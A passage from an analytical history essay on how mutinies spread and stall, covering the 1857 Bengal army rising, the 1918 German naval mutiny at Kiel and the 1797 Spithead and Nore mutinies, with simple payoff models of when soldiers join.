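The mutineers stopped outside Meerut to argue about where to go. Most wanted to head for Agra or the province of Rohilkhand, but a few persuaded the rest to choose Delhi, which had a large arsenal, a Mughal emperor and no British regiments. The first horsemen arrived at about 7:30 a.m. on 11 May. The 54th Native Infantry marched out to stop them but refused to fire, and let them cut down its colonel. Delhi's other two regiments soon joined the mutiny, and the British lost the city that day.

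### What the emperor's name was worth

Bahadur Shah, the emperor, was 82 and lived on a Company pension, with no power outside his palace. His attorney, Ghulam Abbas, later testified that the emperor told the soldiers they had acted "very wickedly". According to Abbas, they replied that they were dead men unless he joined them, and he then laid his hand on their heads one by one. Abbas was defending the emperor in court and had a strong motive to make him sound reluctant.

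The emperor had few troops to offer, but both Hindu and Muslim regiments knew his name. Before 11 May a regiment that broke with the Company had nowhere to go. The 19th Native Infantry had refused its cartridges in February, and the British disbanded it at the end of March. After 11 May Delhi was a focal point, because regiments hundreds of miles apart could each guess that the others would march there. Most mutinous regiments set out for the city, and by mid-August a British spy counted 17,975 mutineers there.

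Delhi's fall also showed that the Company could lose. SATHEE's *Rebels and the Raj*, an Indian textbook chapter, says north India stayed quiet on 12 and 13 May, until word spread that Delhi had fallen and the emperor had blessed the revolt, and then one garrison after another rose. That is nearly right, but a regiment at Ferozepore in the Punjab mutinied on the 13th.

In a proclamation in the emperor's name, the rebels also promised sepoys 10 rupees a month, compared with the Company's seven. Regiments deciding what to do in May could not have known that the emperor had no treasury to pay this from. On 2 September, his government managed only one rupee for each sepoy.

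In many regiments some of the men killed their officers, which made it hard for the rest to stay neutral. Sitaram Pandy, a soldier in the Bengal army, recalled that the instigators' first aim was to implicate the whole regiment. A sepoy who had wanted to wait and see which side won now expected the British to hang him with the others.

### How the mutiny travelled

The risings below are a selection from David's list. The distances are approximate and in a straight line.

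| Date | Station | Miles from Delhi | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Ferozepore | 220 | The 45th Native Infantry mutinies as British troops take over the arsenal |
| 20 May | Aligarh | 75 | Part of the 9th Native Infantry mutinies at a hanging |
| 21 May | Nowshera | 480 | Men of the 55th Native Infantry mutiny after other troops relieve a river guard |
| 28 May | Nasirabad | 220 | The 15th Native Infantry seizes the guns |
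| 30 May | Lucknow | 260 | Parts of three infantry regiments mutiny |
| 31 May | Bareilly | 140 | The whole garrison mutinies |
| 4 June | Benares | 420 | The 37th Native Infantry mutinies during disarmament |
| 4–5 June | Cawnpore | 240 | Four regiments mutiny over one night and the next morning |
| 25 July | Dinapore | 520 | Three infantry regiments mutiny |

The mutiny peaked between 3 and 10 June, when 15 regiments of Bengal infantry rose. News reached them by telegraph, by letter and through men travelling between stations.

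The clearest example of a cascade is the 9th Native Infantry, which was split among several towns south-east of Delhi. In mid-May its men at Etawah killed four fugitive mutineers from Meerut and captured two. At Aligarh, sepoys of the same regiment trapped a landholder who was trying to incite them, and Indian officers sentenced him to death. But at his hanging on 20 May one sepoy called him a martyr to their religion, and the detachment mutinied. Two other detachments followed on 22 May, and the men at Etawah on 23 May. The men at Etawah probably had not acquired a new grievance in a week, but they had learned that their own regiment had changed sides.

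At Nasirabad, the mutiny spread largely through fear of the neighbouring regiment. When the 15th seized the guns, the 30th Native Infantry stayed in formation but would not attack. It waited for a few hours, until at dusk the 15th sent its Indian officers a note warning that the mutineers would fire on them unless they joined by eight o'clock. Waiting was now more dangerous than joining, and the Indian officers advised their British officers to leave.

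The same dependence on others could stop a mutiny. On 18 May, plotters in the 51st Native Infantry at Peshawar wrote to two regiments in nearby outposts, urging them to march in on the 21st. Men of one, the 64th Native Infantry, handed the letter to their colonel. Herbert Edwardes, the local commissioner, believed that the 64th could not act without the other regiment, which had probably refused, and that it gave up the letter to get credit for loyalty. This is a suspicious official's guess, but it shows why a government should be careful about assuming a regiment is safe because it reported a plot.

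### How many mutinied

David estimates what each part of the Bengal army had done by the end of 1857. Irregular cavalry troopers supplied their own horses and served under fewer British officers.

| | Mutinied | Disarmed or disbanded | Stayed loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 40,412 | 26,681 | 6,065 |
| Irregular cavalry | 3,309 | 3,120 | 2,149 |

Among the regulars, 55% mutinied, 36% were disarmed or disbanded by the British, and 8% stayed loyal. These figures are approximate because many regiments are counted at an assumed strength of about 850 men. They also leave out soldiers on leave. Some mutineers went home, and David estimates that around 50,000 trained soldiers fought the British.

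The disarmed soldiers are the hardest to classify because the British took their weapons before they had to choose a side. Probably some would have mutinied and others were loyal men under suspicion. Support for the mutiny could therefore have been anywhere from a little over half of the regulars to about nine-tenths.

### Why the Punjab held

Of the 19 European regiments in the Bengal army's territory, 12 were in or near the Punjab, in the north-west. The telegraph let British commanders learn of the outbreak shortly before most of their sepoys did. On 11 May two signallers in Delhi telegraphed fragmentary news of it to Ambala, where operators passed it on. Brigadier Corbett at Lahore received it the next morning, along with a report from spies that his Indian regiments planned to seize the fort on the 15th. On the 13th he paraded all four regiments in front of British infantry and artillery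 and disarmed them without a shot.

The review in Connections argues that the historian Rosie Llewellyn-Jones overestimates the telegraph's role, because the British lost almost all the lines within hours or days and could not restore them until early 1858. This is a good argument against crediting the telegraph with winning the war, but the message to Lahore needed the line for only a day and arrived in time.

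At Peshawar on 22 May, after finding the 51st's letter and other correspondence, the British disarmed that regiment and four others. Some disarmed regiments still rose. At Lahore most of the 26th Native Infantry mutinied on 30 July without muskets, and about 500 of the 600 men who fled soon died. At Peshawar the 51st rose on 28 August while soldiers were searching its huts for weapons, and the British recaptured and executed more than 700 of its men. Both regiments rose alone and had almost no chance of winning, whereas in May they might have taken a fort.

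### When disarmament set off a mutiny

Disarming sepoys could also cause the mutiny it was meant to prevent. Suppose a sepoy faces the same payoffs as the officer in the first example, who needed a 60% chance of success before he would join a coup and lost nothing if he stayed loyal and the coup failed. If the sepoy instead expects the British to disarm and disgrace him even if he stays loyal, a loss of 4, his cut-off falls to 33%. If he expects to be shot whether he mutinies or not, a loss of 6, he has nothing to lose by joining, however poor the odds. A rumour that British troops are coming therefore lowers the chance of success he needs before he joins, and a real column of British troops makes the rumour easy to believe.

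Benares is the best test. On 4 June news arrived that a regiment had mutinied at Azimgarh, 50 miles away, and Lieutenant-Colonel James Neill persuaded the local commander to disarm the 37th Native Infantry at once. The 37th's commander, Spottiswoode, began disarming it before the British and Sikh troops were in position. Several companies had put away their muskets when a few men called out that the British were coming to shoot them. Spottiswoode rode off to hold back the advancing troops, but an Indian sergeant fired, others in his company followed, and the men ran for their weapons. In the confusion, irregular cavalry apparently fired towards the Sikhs, who fired back. The British gunners thought the Sikhs had mutinied too and opened fire on them.

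It is unclear whether the 37th would have stayed loyal otherwise. Spottiswoode believed that most of it was loyal, but he had spent 20 of the previous 22 years away from the regiment. David thinks a few plotters used the cry about British troops to frighten everyone else, as plotters had at other stations where it was plainly false. At Benares, though, British troops really were advancing. The best evidence that the regiment might have stayed loyal is that one of its companies at nearby Chunar, which had the same grievances but had not been fired on, did so even after it heard about the mutiny.

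The case is stronger for the Sikhs. A week earlier they had handed over a trooper who tried to incite them, and more than 200 stayed loyal even after the shooting, some of them guarding the treasury. But two companies at Jaunpur killed their British officer when they heard what had happened at Benares. The regiment's adjutant admitted that some men may already have been disaffected, but the gunners probably turned many others against the British.

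At Cawnpore the claim is true of only part of the garrison. The 2nd Light Cavalry and the 1st Native Infantry mutinied on the night of 4 June, before anyone tried to disarm them. The 53rd and 56th Native Infantry were still in their lines the next morning, without their British officers, whom General Wheeler had ordered into his entrenchment. A sepoy of the 53rd said that two companies had plotted to seize the colours and the treasure, but that most of the men held back until Wheeler, thinking both regiments had mutinied, had his artillery fire on them. Even then, forty-seven officers and men of the 53rd remained loyal. Wheeler probably lost much of that regiment by firing on it, but he had already lost half of his Indian regiments by then.

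Disarmament worked at Lahore and went wrong at Benares partly because Corbett, at Lahore, had his guns in place before he gave the order. He also acted two days after Delhi fell, while the men at Benares had had three weeks to hear about other regiments. Agra complicates the comparison, because the British disarmed two regiments there without a fight on 31 May, the morning after hearing that detachments of both had mutinied at Mathura. We can't tell from a count of successes and failures how dangerous disarmament was, because commanders mostly used it on regiments they already feared.

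### Why Madras and Bombay did not follow

David concludes that problems particular to the Bengal army were the essential cause of the mutiny. He contrasts it with the Madras and Bombay armies in recruitment, professional grievances, relations with officers and discipline. Bengal sepoys had poor prospects of promotion, and ambitious British officers preferred staff jobs to serving with them. If he is right, soldiers in the other two armies heard news of the mutiny but did not have the same reasons to act on it.

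The armies also differed in how closely their recruits were tied to one another. Dasgupta (2007) describes the Bengal army as a somewhat closed institution, dominated by ties of caste, clan and village. Sepoys built their own huts, much as they did at home, and regularly went back on leave. A rumour could therefore pass between regiments through brothers and neighbours, and a man who accepted a suspect cartridge might have to face his whole village. The Madras army recruited mainly in the south, so its men had fewer relatives among the mutineers and less reason to care what a Bengal regiment thought of them.

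British force is a poor explanation for where the mutiny stopped. In May 1857 Madras had about six European regiments in India and Bombay about five, fewer than Bengal had, both in total and relative to the size of their armies. But the three armies differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

Some units of the Bombay army were unreliable. Its most serious mutiny was by the 27th Native Infantry at Kolhapur, and David counts Kolhapur's former ruling family among those readier to risk rebellion. The 1st Bombay Lancers were stationed at Nasirabad beside the Bengal regiments that mutinied. When ordered to retake the guns, they rode forward and then veered away, leaving two of their officers to die. They apparently sympathized with the mutineers too much to fight them but not enough to join them, and they left with the British.

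Troops with different backgrounds also stayed loyal inside Bengal's own territory, including, by David's estimates, about 12,400 soldiers of the Punjab Irregular Force and nearly all the Gurkha battalions. They had heard about Delhi too, so the news was not enough to make every unit mutiny.

### A plot, a panic or a shared grievance?

James Cracroft Wilson, whom the British appointed to punish rebels and reward loyal Indians, concluded that committees of about three men in each regiment had planned a general mutiny for Sunday 31 May. On this theory, Meerut rose three weeks too early. Regiments at Bareilly and Shahjahanpur did mutiny that Sunday, but Wilson never specified his evidence, and the week with the most mutinies came later. His fellow commissioner, Major G. W. Williams, thought that if there was such a plot, the Meerut troops were "rash and insane" to spoil it. Williams believed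 that each regiment was prompted to mutiny by those that had mutinied before it.

David takes a middle position, that a loose network of plotters was ready to start mutinies when a chance came but had set no common date. His best evidence comes from before the outbreak. On 3 May men of an irregular regiment at Lucknow wrote to the 48th Native Infantry that they had acted for the faith and awaited its orders. On the evening of 9 May an Indian officer at Meerut warned a British lieutenant that the infantry would rise the next day, and someone cut the telegraph line to Delhi before four o'clock on the 10th, about an hour before the rising. The warning and the cut line make it hard to believe that nothing was planned at Meerut. Much of the evidence for a wider plot is weaker, because it comes from the emperor's trial, where the prosecution wanted to prove a conspiracy and witnesses had reason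 to please it.

According to Connections, Wagner instead sees a panic, in which long dissatisfaction with British rule was followed by a series of rumours and a spontaneous outbreak. Early in 1857, village watchmen in northern India passed flat loaves called chapatis from village to village. In testimony reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Pass It On*, one watchman tells another to make ten more and give two to each of the five nearest watchmen. Believers in a plot took this for a secret signal, but Wagner links it to an outbreak of cholera. The chapatis made a poor signal in any case, because even people who knew that everyone had received them did not know what anyone was supposed to do. The rumour that British troops were coming to disarm a regiment was far more useful to a plotter, because it gave every man a reason to fetch his musket immediately.

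The outbreak at Meerut could have involved both a plot and a panic, since a handful of men may have planned to start the rumour, and the hundreds who then ran for their weapons may have been genuinely afraid.

The historian Rudrangshu Mukherjee describes the later risings as a contagion. David objects that a pure contagion would have spread outwards from Delhi in rough circles, whereas some of the earliest mutinies were in places as distant as Nowshera and Nasirabad. But it would have spread in circles only if news travelled at the same speed in every direction. A contagion that spread through the telegraph and personal ties could look scattered on a map. The telegraph carried the news to the Punjab within a day, and British precautions there then forced some regiments to decide early whether to mutiny. The 15th at Nasirabad had recently arrived from Meerut, so it had personal ties to the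 first mutineers.

The mutinies may have had a common cause that affected regiments regardless of their distance from Meerut. The cartridges had alarmed regiments across northern India for months. On the morning of 10 May, hours before the rising at Meerut, men of the 60th Native Infantry at Ambala broke into their weapon stores after a rumour that British troops were coming for them. Their colonel, who had served with them for almost 30 years, talked them into returning the muskets. The regiment mutinied on 10 June at Rohtak, near Delhi. Its grievance was enough to cause a panic in May, but it did not mutiny until rebels held Delhi, the emperor's city, and dozens of other regiments had risen.

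Historians still disagree about the mutineers' grievance. David thinks the plotters used the cartridges as a pretext and mainly wanted a better employer. He cites a prosecutor's point that the mutineers readily fired the same cartridges at the British. Connections casts doubt on the employment motive. The prosecutor's point is also weaker than it looks, because the 85 troopers had offered to use the cartridges once every regiment did, and in rebel Delhi a sepoy who loaded one no longer had to fear being the only man in his village who had.

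## How did a refusal in the German fleet become a revolution in 1918?

As at Meerut, the German naval mutiny of 1918 grew after officers imprisoned men for an earlier refusal. German sailors had learned the year before that such prisoners could be executed. On 1 August 1917, 49 men of the battleship *Prinzregent Luitpold* walked off their ship at Wilhelmshaven, a naval base on the North Sea, because their officers had cancelled some free time and a film. The officers arrested eleven men, and the next day almost the whole crew of 600 left the ship in protest. On 26 August a court martial sentenced five sailors to death. Ten days later a firing squad shot two of them, Albin Köbis and Max Reichpietsch.

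In *Meuterei der Matrosen 1918*, Epkenhans traces the unrest to bad food, scarce leave and harsh punishments on ships where the officers still lived in luxury. Some of the men also demanded peace. In his view, the punishments of 1917 made it plain that the officers had no intention of changing their ways. Sailors could also see that one crew's protest had not protected the men whom the officers picked out as leaders, even though their comrades had had ten days to save them.

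### The last sortie

On 29 September 1918 the army's leaders told the German government to seek an armistice, and within a week the public knew the war was going badly enough for Germany to ask for one. The naval command planned a last battle anyway. The fleet would raid the coast of Flanders and the Thames estuary, draw the British fleet over new minefields and past waiting submarines, and fight it near the Dutch island of Terschelling. On 25 October the vice-chancellor told Admiral Reinhard Scheer, the head of the naval command, that the government would not break off the peace talks. Scheer approved the plan two days later without telling the government what it involved.

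Historians disagree about what the admirals wanted from the operation. Daniel Horn's history of the German naval mutinies (1969) repeatedly uses the phrase "suicide fleet" and describes officers whose feudal code of honour made them want to die in battle. Wilhelm Deist argued in 1966 that they mainly wanted to save the navy's honour, which would make it easier to build a new fleet after the war. Hill (1988), who compares the main accounts in *Signal zur Konterrevolution?*, thinks they also hoped to bring down the government, and finds little evidence that many of them wanted to die. One officer, Ernst von Weizsäcker, gave the operation a 40% chance of success, 50% of no result and 10% of disaster.

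The crews knew nothing of these odds, but they could see the preparations. Kuhl (2026), in *Die Linie des Aufruhrs*, reconstructs what they knew from officers' reports and the few surviving accounts by sailors. Ships took on unusual amounts of coal and ammunition. Worn-out battleships returned to service, and some sailors noticed officers laying out charts of the English coast. Rumours spread from ship to ship on the small boats that carried mail and men on leave. According to Epkenhans, the rear funnels were already red, the German navy's marking for battle. Anyone in the anchorage could see a red funnel and know that the other crews had seen it too.

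### Four battleships refuse

The fleet was due to sail on 30 October. The evening before, crews of III Squadron gathered on deck against orders. The squadron had five modern battleships with about 1,000 sailors each. Kuhl compiled the numbers below from reports by the ships' officers.

| Ship | Time | Men who took part |
|---|---|---|
| *Kronprinz Wilhelm* | About 8 p.m. | About 1,000, the whole crew |
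| *König* | About 8 p.m. | 500–600 |
| *Großer Kurfürst* | About 10 p.m. | About 200 |
| *Markgraf* | About 10.30 p.m. | 800–1,000 |
| *Bayern* | Unclear | Only slogans and a note on the walls |

The ships lay close together, so the times don't show whether one crew was following another. Men on the *Großer Kurfürst* seemed to be trying to contact other ships, and those on the *Markgraf* cheered so loudly that men on the ship ahead asked what the noise was about. But that afternoon the *König*'s first officer had already heard that some of his men planned to stop feeding the boilers once the fleet was at sea. So at least one crew had begun to plan a refusal before it saw anyone else refuse. The sortie gave every crew a reason to refuse at the same time, and each crew learned from the cheering that others were resisting too.

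At 2 a.m. the fleet command postponed the sailing. Karl Bock, a stoker on the *Markgraf*, wrote to his sister that the men had agreed not to sail and had got their way.

### Why refusal had become cheaper

The officer in the first example, who stood to lose 6 by joining a failed coup, had a cut-off of 60%. A sailor in October 1918 had less to lose by refusing. If he expected an amnesty when the war ended, he might count the punishment for a failed mutiny as a loss of 3, which would lower his cut-off to 43%. He also had more to lose by obeying, because he could die in the battle, while a mutineer jailed ashore would miss it. If he counted that risk as a loss of 2, his cut-off would be 50% with the officer's punishment of 6 and 20% with the lighter punishment of 3.

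Bock's letter suggests that defiance had become less dangerous but still carried risk. When a warrant officer asked someone to step forward and speak for the crowd, most men held back because they feared heavy punishment. One came forward only after they felt sure that the danger had passed. Defeat alone was not enough to start a mutiny. The public had known about the request for an armistice for more than three weeks before the four crews refused. In that time the *König*'s crew had disobeyed orders over inedible cabbage, but nothing on the scale of 29 October happened until the sailors thought they were about to sail.

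### The crews that gave in

Torpedo-boat commanders still trusted their men and pressed for a smaller raid on the English coast. When the fleet prepared for it on the night of 30 October, men on the battleship *Thüringen*, in another squadron, put out the boiler fires. The fleet command sent a submarine and torpedo boats and threatened to sink the ship, and the crew surrendered. The crew of the *Helgoland* did much the same. Kuhl puts the number of arrests at about 600.

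A sailor on the torpedo boat *B 97* described the standoff in a letter home. He wrote that he felt helpless rage as his boat aimed its guns at the *Thüringen*, but his crew had no agreement with the other boats and no one to support them. He insisted that they would never have fired. A newspaper printed the letter on 12 November, when it was safe to make that claim, and nobody has identified the writer. If he was telling the truth, the mutineers surrendered to men who were on their side, because neither crew could be sure of the other.

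The command still had to give up the second raid on the morning of 31 October. Scheer wrote to his wife that sinking a ship might have set off a gigantic revolt.

### The squadron goes to Kiel

The fleet's chief of staff wanted to send III Squadron to an anchorage near Cuxhaven, on the North Sea. The squadron's commander, Vice-Admiral Hugo Kraft, insisted on taking it to Kiel, its home port on the Baltic, which the ships had not visited for nine months. He thought leave there would calm the crews. But his officers had reported that the men cared much more about peace than rest days, and Kraft himself had written that complaints about leave and food were a pretext.

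The squadron left on 31 October, and the crews carried out manoeuvres on the way without trouble. Kraft then had 48 men of the *Markgraf* arrested: 23 stokers who had refused to work at the boilers, 20 sentries who had not reported for duty and five supposed ringleaders. The ships reached Kiel soon after midnight on 1 November, and Kraft let many of the remaining men go ashore.

Kiel was an especially bad choice of port. About 50,000 naval personnel were crowded into the city, some of them sleeping in schools and gymnasiums. Kiel also had about 70,000 manual workers, who had gone on strike against the war in January, and many sailors worked beside them in the shipyards.

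### Why the arrests made the crews hurry

The crews had calmed down once the ships turned away from the enemy, but the arrests stirred them up again. Sailors later said that their officers had promised not to punish anyone. One of the squadron's delegates explained that the men could not accept punishments because "we were all in it". At least 800 men on the *Markgraf* had joined the protest, so each of those still free could imagine being arrested next. Mark Jones's *Kiel Mutiny* (1914-1918-online, 2016) describes the prisoners' fate as the most important motive of the protests on 1 and 2 November, and says that memories of 1917 led many men to join them.

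The threat of another sea battle had receded, but a court martial could try the prisoners within days, so the sailors had a reason to act immediately. Moderates and revolutionaries could both support demanding the prisoners' release, and the prison gave the sailors a place to march to.

On 1 November about 250 sailors met in Kiel's trade union hall and sent delegations to their captains, who refused to release the prisoners. The authorities closed the hall to them the next day, so 500 to 600 people met on a drill ground. Most speakers talked about the prisoners, but Karl Artelt, a sailor who belonged to the Independent Social Democrats, an anti-war party, called for the overthrow of the ruling class. On 3 November the crowd numbered 5,000 to 6,000, about four-fifths of them sailors, according to *Time Line Sailors' Mutiny (Sailors' Revolt) in Kiel, Germany 1918*. The crowd set off for the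 military prison, and some marchers armed themselves on the way.

At about seven that evening a patrol blocked the road and fired into the crowd. Seven people died at once, and two of the 29 injured died later. Sources differ more over the number of prisoners. German History in Documents and Images' *Sailors' Uprising in Wilhelmshaven (November 6, 1918)* says the navy sent about 1,000 arrested men to Kiel. Kuhl's count of about 600 arrests off Wilhelmshaven and about 100 from III Squadron is probably better because it is based on the officers' own reports.

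### The troops who would not act

The shooting scattered the marchers, and for a few hours it seemed to have worked. Admiral Wilhelm Souchon, who had become governor of Kiel four days earlier, had asked for infantry from other towns that evening, but he now cancelled the request. By morning armed sailors were moving from barracks to barracks, and he had to ask for troops again.

| Monday 4 November | Event |
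|---|---|
| About noon | Infantry from Rendsburg arrives |
| 1 p.m. | Sailors in the large barracks at Wik, north of the centre, refuse to obey |
| 1.30 p.m. | The town commander admits that he has lost control |
| About 3 p.m. | Souchon agrees to free the prisoners |
| About 4 p.m. | III Squadron leaves, without the *König* and about 1,000 men still ashore |
| 7.30 p.m. | Two envoys from the government in Berlin arrive |

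The Rendsburg infantry probably met Artelt on the road, and they marched away after he spoke to them. Units from Neumünster and Schleswig came too late, and some of their men joined the rebels. About 500 men from Lübeck brought six machine guns, but they lost their weapons on arrival and were home by four the next morning.

These soldiers behaved much like units that wait to see which side is winning and then join it. The patrol on 3 November fired while most of the garrison was still obeying orders, whereas the reinforcements arrived as the garrison was changing sides. Souchon lost a night by cancelling his request, and that delay may therefore have decided the outcome in Kiel. But some troops had sympathised with the sailors much earlier. On 2 November, a company of marines went to arrest people leaving the drill ground, and some of the marines shouted at them to run away. The company surrounded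 about 70 men and let them all escape. Nobody could have thought then that the mutineers were winning, so reluctance to act against fellow servicemen explains this better than guesses about the outcome.

The naval command ordered a blockade of Kiel by land and sea on 5 November and repeated the order on each of the next two days. In his 1978 history of the revolution in Kiel, still a standard work, Dirk Dähnhardt concluded that the plan failed only for lack of troops. General Adalbert von Falk, who was trying to assemble them, later wrote that "the events were faster than me".

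### Would Kiel have risen without the squadron?

Kraft later argued that it would have, because the shore units were already disaffected. He has some support from the casualty lists, which contain few men from his ships, and from the records of the negotiations, which mention only one of his stokers. Kuhl replies that Kraft brought angry crews together with workers who were ready to strike. Most of those at the first meeting in the union hall came from those crews, and the crowd on 3 November was marching to free their comrades.

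Wilhelmshaven is a rough comparison for Kiel. The refusals had begun on ships anchored nearby, and the officers there had made far more arrests, yet the town did not fall to the rebels until 6 November, two days after Kiel. This suggests that the squadron's arrival in Kiel sped up the revolt and determined where it began, but it can't show that Wilhelmshaven would have stayed quiet without news from Kiel.

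Sending the squadron away from Kiel spread the mutiny further. When the *Kronprinz Wilhelm* left on 4 November, her crew noticed that the other ships were not following. The men did not want the others to call them traitors, so they made the captain stop the engines until the rest caught up. On the afternoon of 5 November, Kraft let about 2,000 men from his ships ashore near Lübeck.

Lübeck's newspapers had printed the news from Kiel that day, and the city's infantry had just come back disarmed. Groups of sailors went to talk to the soldiers in their quarters. That evening one sailor urged a packed Social Democratic meeting to join the Kiel movement, and a procession then went from barracks to barracks, gathering soldiers. By late that night the rebels held the garrison. The soldiers had long been discontented, but they revolted within hours of the sailors' arrival.

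### Why other garrisons copied the councils

A soldiers' council is a committee of soldiers that claims authority over their officers. On Artelt's initiative, the sailors at Wik formed Kiel's first on 4 November. That night sailors and workers drew up fourteen points, which they published the next morning. They demanded free speech and freedom for political prisoners. Returning sailors were not to be punished, the fleet was not to sail, and all outside troops were to leave. Officers who accepted the council's measures could stay, but every new measure would need the council's consent.

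Councils were already familiar. Russian soldiers had formed them in 1917, Kiel's strikers had briefly set up a workers' council in January 1918, and men on the *Markgraf* had cheered for a "soldiers' council" on 29 October. Kiel had just provided a successful German example. Soldiers in other garrisons could elect a council without a famous leader or a plan of their own, and expect others to do the same, which made the council a focal point. Officers also had a reason not to fight, since the terms let those who went along keep their posts.

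According to Erich Kuttner's *Von Kiel bis Berlin* (1918), one of the earliest accounts, the sailors realised that their movement could not last if it stayed in Kiel. They spread it through the links between ships and sent armed parties by rail. Sailors who went home on leave carried the revolution with them, and this spread it as much as planning did. Epkenhans blames Gustav Noske, a Social Democrat and one of the two government envoys, for sending most of the sailors home in the hope of calming things down.

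| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Kiel | Ships raise red flags, and workers begin a general strike |
| 5 November | Cologne and the Ruhr | Sailors from Kiel arrive and help to overthrow the authorities |
| 6 November | Hamburg and Wilhelmshaven | Revolutionaries take control |
| 7 November | Munich | Revolutionaries overthrow the king of Bavaria |
| 9 November | Berlin | The chancellor announces the Kaiser's abdication, and a Social Democrat proclaims a republic |

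The early risings spread along the coast and the railways, as we would expect in a cascade. In Bremen, sailors being taken inland from Wilhelmshaven as prisoners freed themselves at the railway station. But the arrival of sailors was not enough to bring down a city's government. About 800 armed sailors with leave passes reached Berlin, probably on 5 November, and the government there lasted another four days. The garrisons that collapsed usually put up hardly any resistance, which is hard to explain without the defeat and exhaustion they all shared. The sailors' journeys explain the order of the risings better than they explain why so few soldiers defended the old government.

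### What had changed since 1917

In both 1917 and 1918, the crews had bad food, resented their officers and saw comrades arrested. They were also loyal to those comrades in both years. In 1917, that loyalty led almost 600 men to leave the *Prinzregent Luitpold* within a day. It explains why the crews acted when they did in November 1918, but not why they succeeded.

One difference was that the sortie threatened every crew in the fleet, whereas the cancelled film had affected only one ship. The admirals had also gathered the crews in one place to carry out the sortie. Another difference was that the 1918 refusal worked. The fleet command called off the operation within hours, so the sailors arrived in Kiel knowing that their admirals could back down.

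The end of the war also weakened the authorities' threats. In August 1917 the navy expected to fight on for years and could count on others to help it punish mutineers. By November 1918 the government was negotiating for peace and the admirals had defied it, so a mutineer could claim to be the loyal one. All these things changed together, and two cases can't show which mattered most. Defeat is the most plausible underlying change, because it led to the sortie, made refusal less risky and left the admirals short of reliable troops.

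### Did the sailors want a revolution?

Jones believes that the leaders of the October mutiny wanted to save their lives, and that by 1 November the protesters' aims ranged from preventing another operation to starting a socialist revolution. According to Hill, Deist was not surprised that sailors spoke of a "death voyage". If Deist and Horn read the plan correctly, a sailor could have refused to take part without having any political aims.

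Kuhl argues that the crews had a more political motive, and that they refused in order to defend the new government, whose peace talks they thought their officers were sabotaging. Officers' reports from 30 and 31 October record the men saying this, so they did not invent the reason afterwards. But it was also the most respectable reason a mutineer could give. The same crowds shouted that they did not want to be shot to pieces, and some cheered for the Bolsheviks.

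Historians also disagree about the fourteen points. Dähnhardt saw them as mainly an attack on the military system, with no real political goals. Epkenhans disagrees, pointing to the demands for a free press and the release of political prisoners. He adds that earlier demands had included the Kaiser's abdication and a people's republic, which the government's envoys had said they had no authority to accept. The published list may therefore understate what some of the rebels wanted. On 6 November a large meeting of sailors unanimously rejected Noske's proposal to end the rebellion.

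The men also had a practical reason to demand more each day. They had committed a crime that could carry the death penalty, and a promise of amnesty would give them little protection if the same admirals regained control. A sailor who had only wanted to avoid a battle in October could therefore need a new government by November to be safe.

Events in III Squadron suggest that its crews had no plan for revolution. Off Lübeck, their officers argued that the government had not authorised red flags, and many of the men took this seriously enough to send delegates to Berlin on 7 November. The officials there sided with the officers and tried to put the delegates off. The crews formed their own councils and stripped the officers of their power only after this. They sailed back into Kiel under red flags on 9 November, the day the Kaiser fell.

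## Why do many mutinies stall?

Few mutinies go as far as the one at Kiel. Many end because the men get some of what they asked for, and others because they lose support. In the spring of 1797 the British navy faced one of each. At Spithead, an anchorage off Portsmouth, the crews of 16 battleships stayed together for a month and won a pay rise and a pardon. At the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, a similar mutiny began before the first had ended and eventually grew to 33 ships. Those crews won nothing and went back to their officers ship by ship, and the navy hanged more than two dozen men.

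### How Spithead held together

Pay was a major cause of both mutinies. *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action* (Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran, 2016) reports that seamen's basic wages had not risen since 1652, and that the government had recently improved soldiers' pay but not seamen's. Early in 1797 crews passed round protest letters known as round robins, signed in a circle so that no name came first. *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion* (Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood, 2015) notes that the navy punished ringleaders more harshly than followers, so the circle made it safer to sign early. By 30 March the fleet's commander, Lord Bridport, had petitions from 11 ships. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, did not answer them and ordered him to sea.

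On 16 April the men of the *Queen Charlotte* climbed the rigging and gave three cheers. The other crews cheered back, so everyone in the anchorage knew the rest were refusing too. Each crew chose two delegates, who met aboard the *Queen Charlotte*. The seamen had sworn to stand together and obey their leaders. The delegates insisted on a king's pardon for everyone and an act of Parliament to raise pay.

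The Spithead mutineers also kept their main demands narrow, asking for better pay, food and care of the sick, and they promised to sail if the French fleet came out. A seaman who disliked radicals could support all of this. In late April most crews accepted an offer and went back to duty, but Parliament was slow to vote the money and the crews began to suspect a trick. On 7 May they mutinied again, and officers on the *London* fired on their own men. Even then no crew broke away. By 15 May they had a pay rise and a pardon.

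### How the Nore came apart

The crew of the *Sandwich* seized their ship at the Nore on 12 May, raised a red flag and gave three cheers. Several nearby crews followed immediately. They copied Spithead's methods, appointing two delegates from each ship and having every man take an oath. The delegates formed a council and elected a seaman, Richard Parker, as president.

The ships at the Nore were a mixed group from several ports. On about half a dozen of them, the mutineers were too weak to bring the rest of the crew along without the threat of the *Sandwich*'s guns. Those crews had little reason to stay in the mutiny once they could get out of range.

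The settlement at Spithead weakened the Nore mutiny further, because the government meant its terms to cover the whole navy, so men who had mutinied over wages had already won. On 20 May the council demanded much more, including shore leave, the right to have abusive officers replaced and a fairer division of prize money. The men who had mutinied over wages now risked hanging for demands they might not care much about. The government refused the demands, cut off the fleet's mail and supplies, and offered to pardon crews that returned to duty.

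The delegates knew about the pardon and the pay rise because they had sent men to Spithead to find out. They hid the news from the crews or told them the settlement was a fraud. Officers the mutineers had left on board tried to get the pardon read aloud. On 29 May Captain Cunningham of the frigate *Clyde* read it to his men, who gave three cheers and sailed away under fire. The *San Fiorenzo* soon followed.

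The council replied by blockading the Thames. This trapped more than a hundred merchant ships and turned the public against the mutiny. About a dozen ships arrived from Yarmouth to join it, but their crews were badly divided. In early June the government placed guns on the shore and removed the buoys that marked the channels. The council gave up on 15 June.

### The fear of being last

Suppose a crew at the Nore has the same stakes as the officer in the first example. It gains 3 if the mutiny wins and loses 6 if the mutiny collapses while the crew is still in it. The crew can also leave early, and whether it does depends on what it expects to happen if it leaves.

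| What the crew believes | Value of leaving | Chance of victory it needs in order to stay |
|---|---|---|
| The navy will punish it anyway, or other ships will fire on it | −4 | 22% |
| The navy will pardon it | 0 | 67% |
| The navy will pardon it, and it will get the Spithead pay rise | 1 | 78% |

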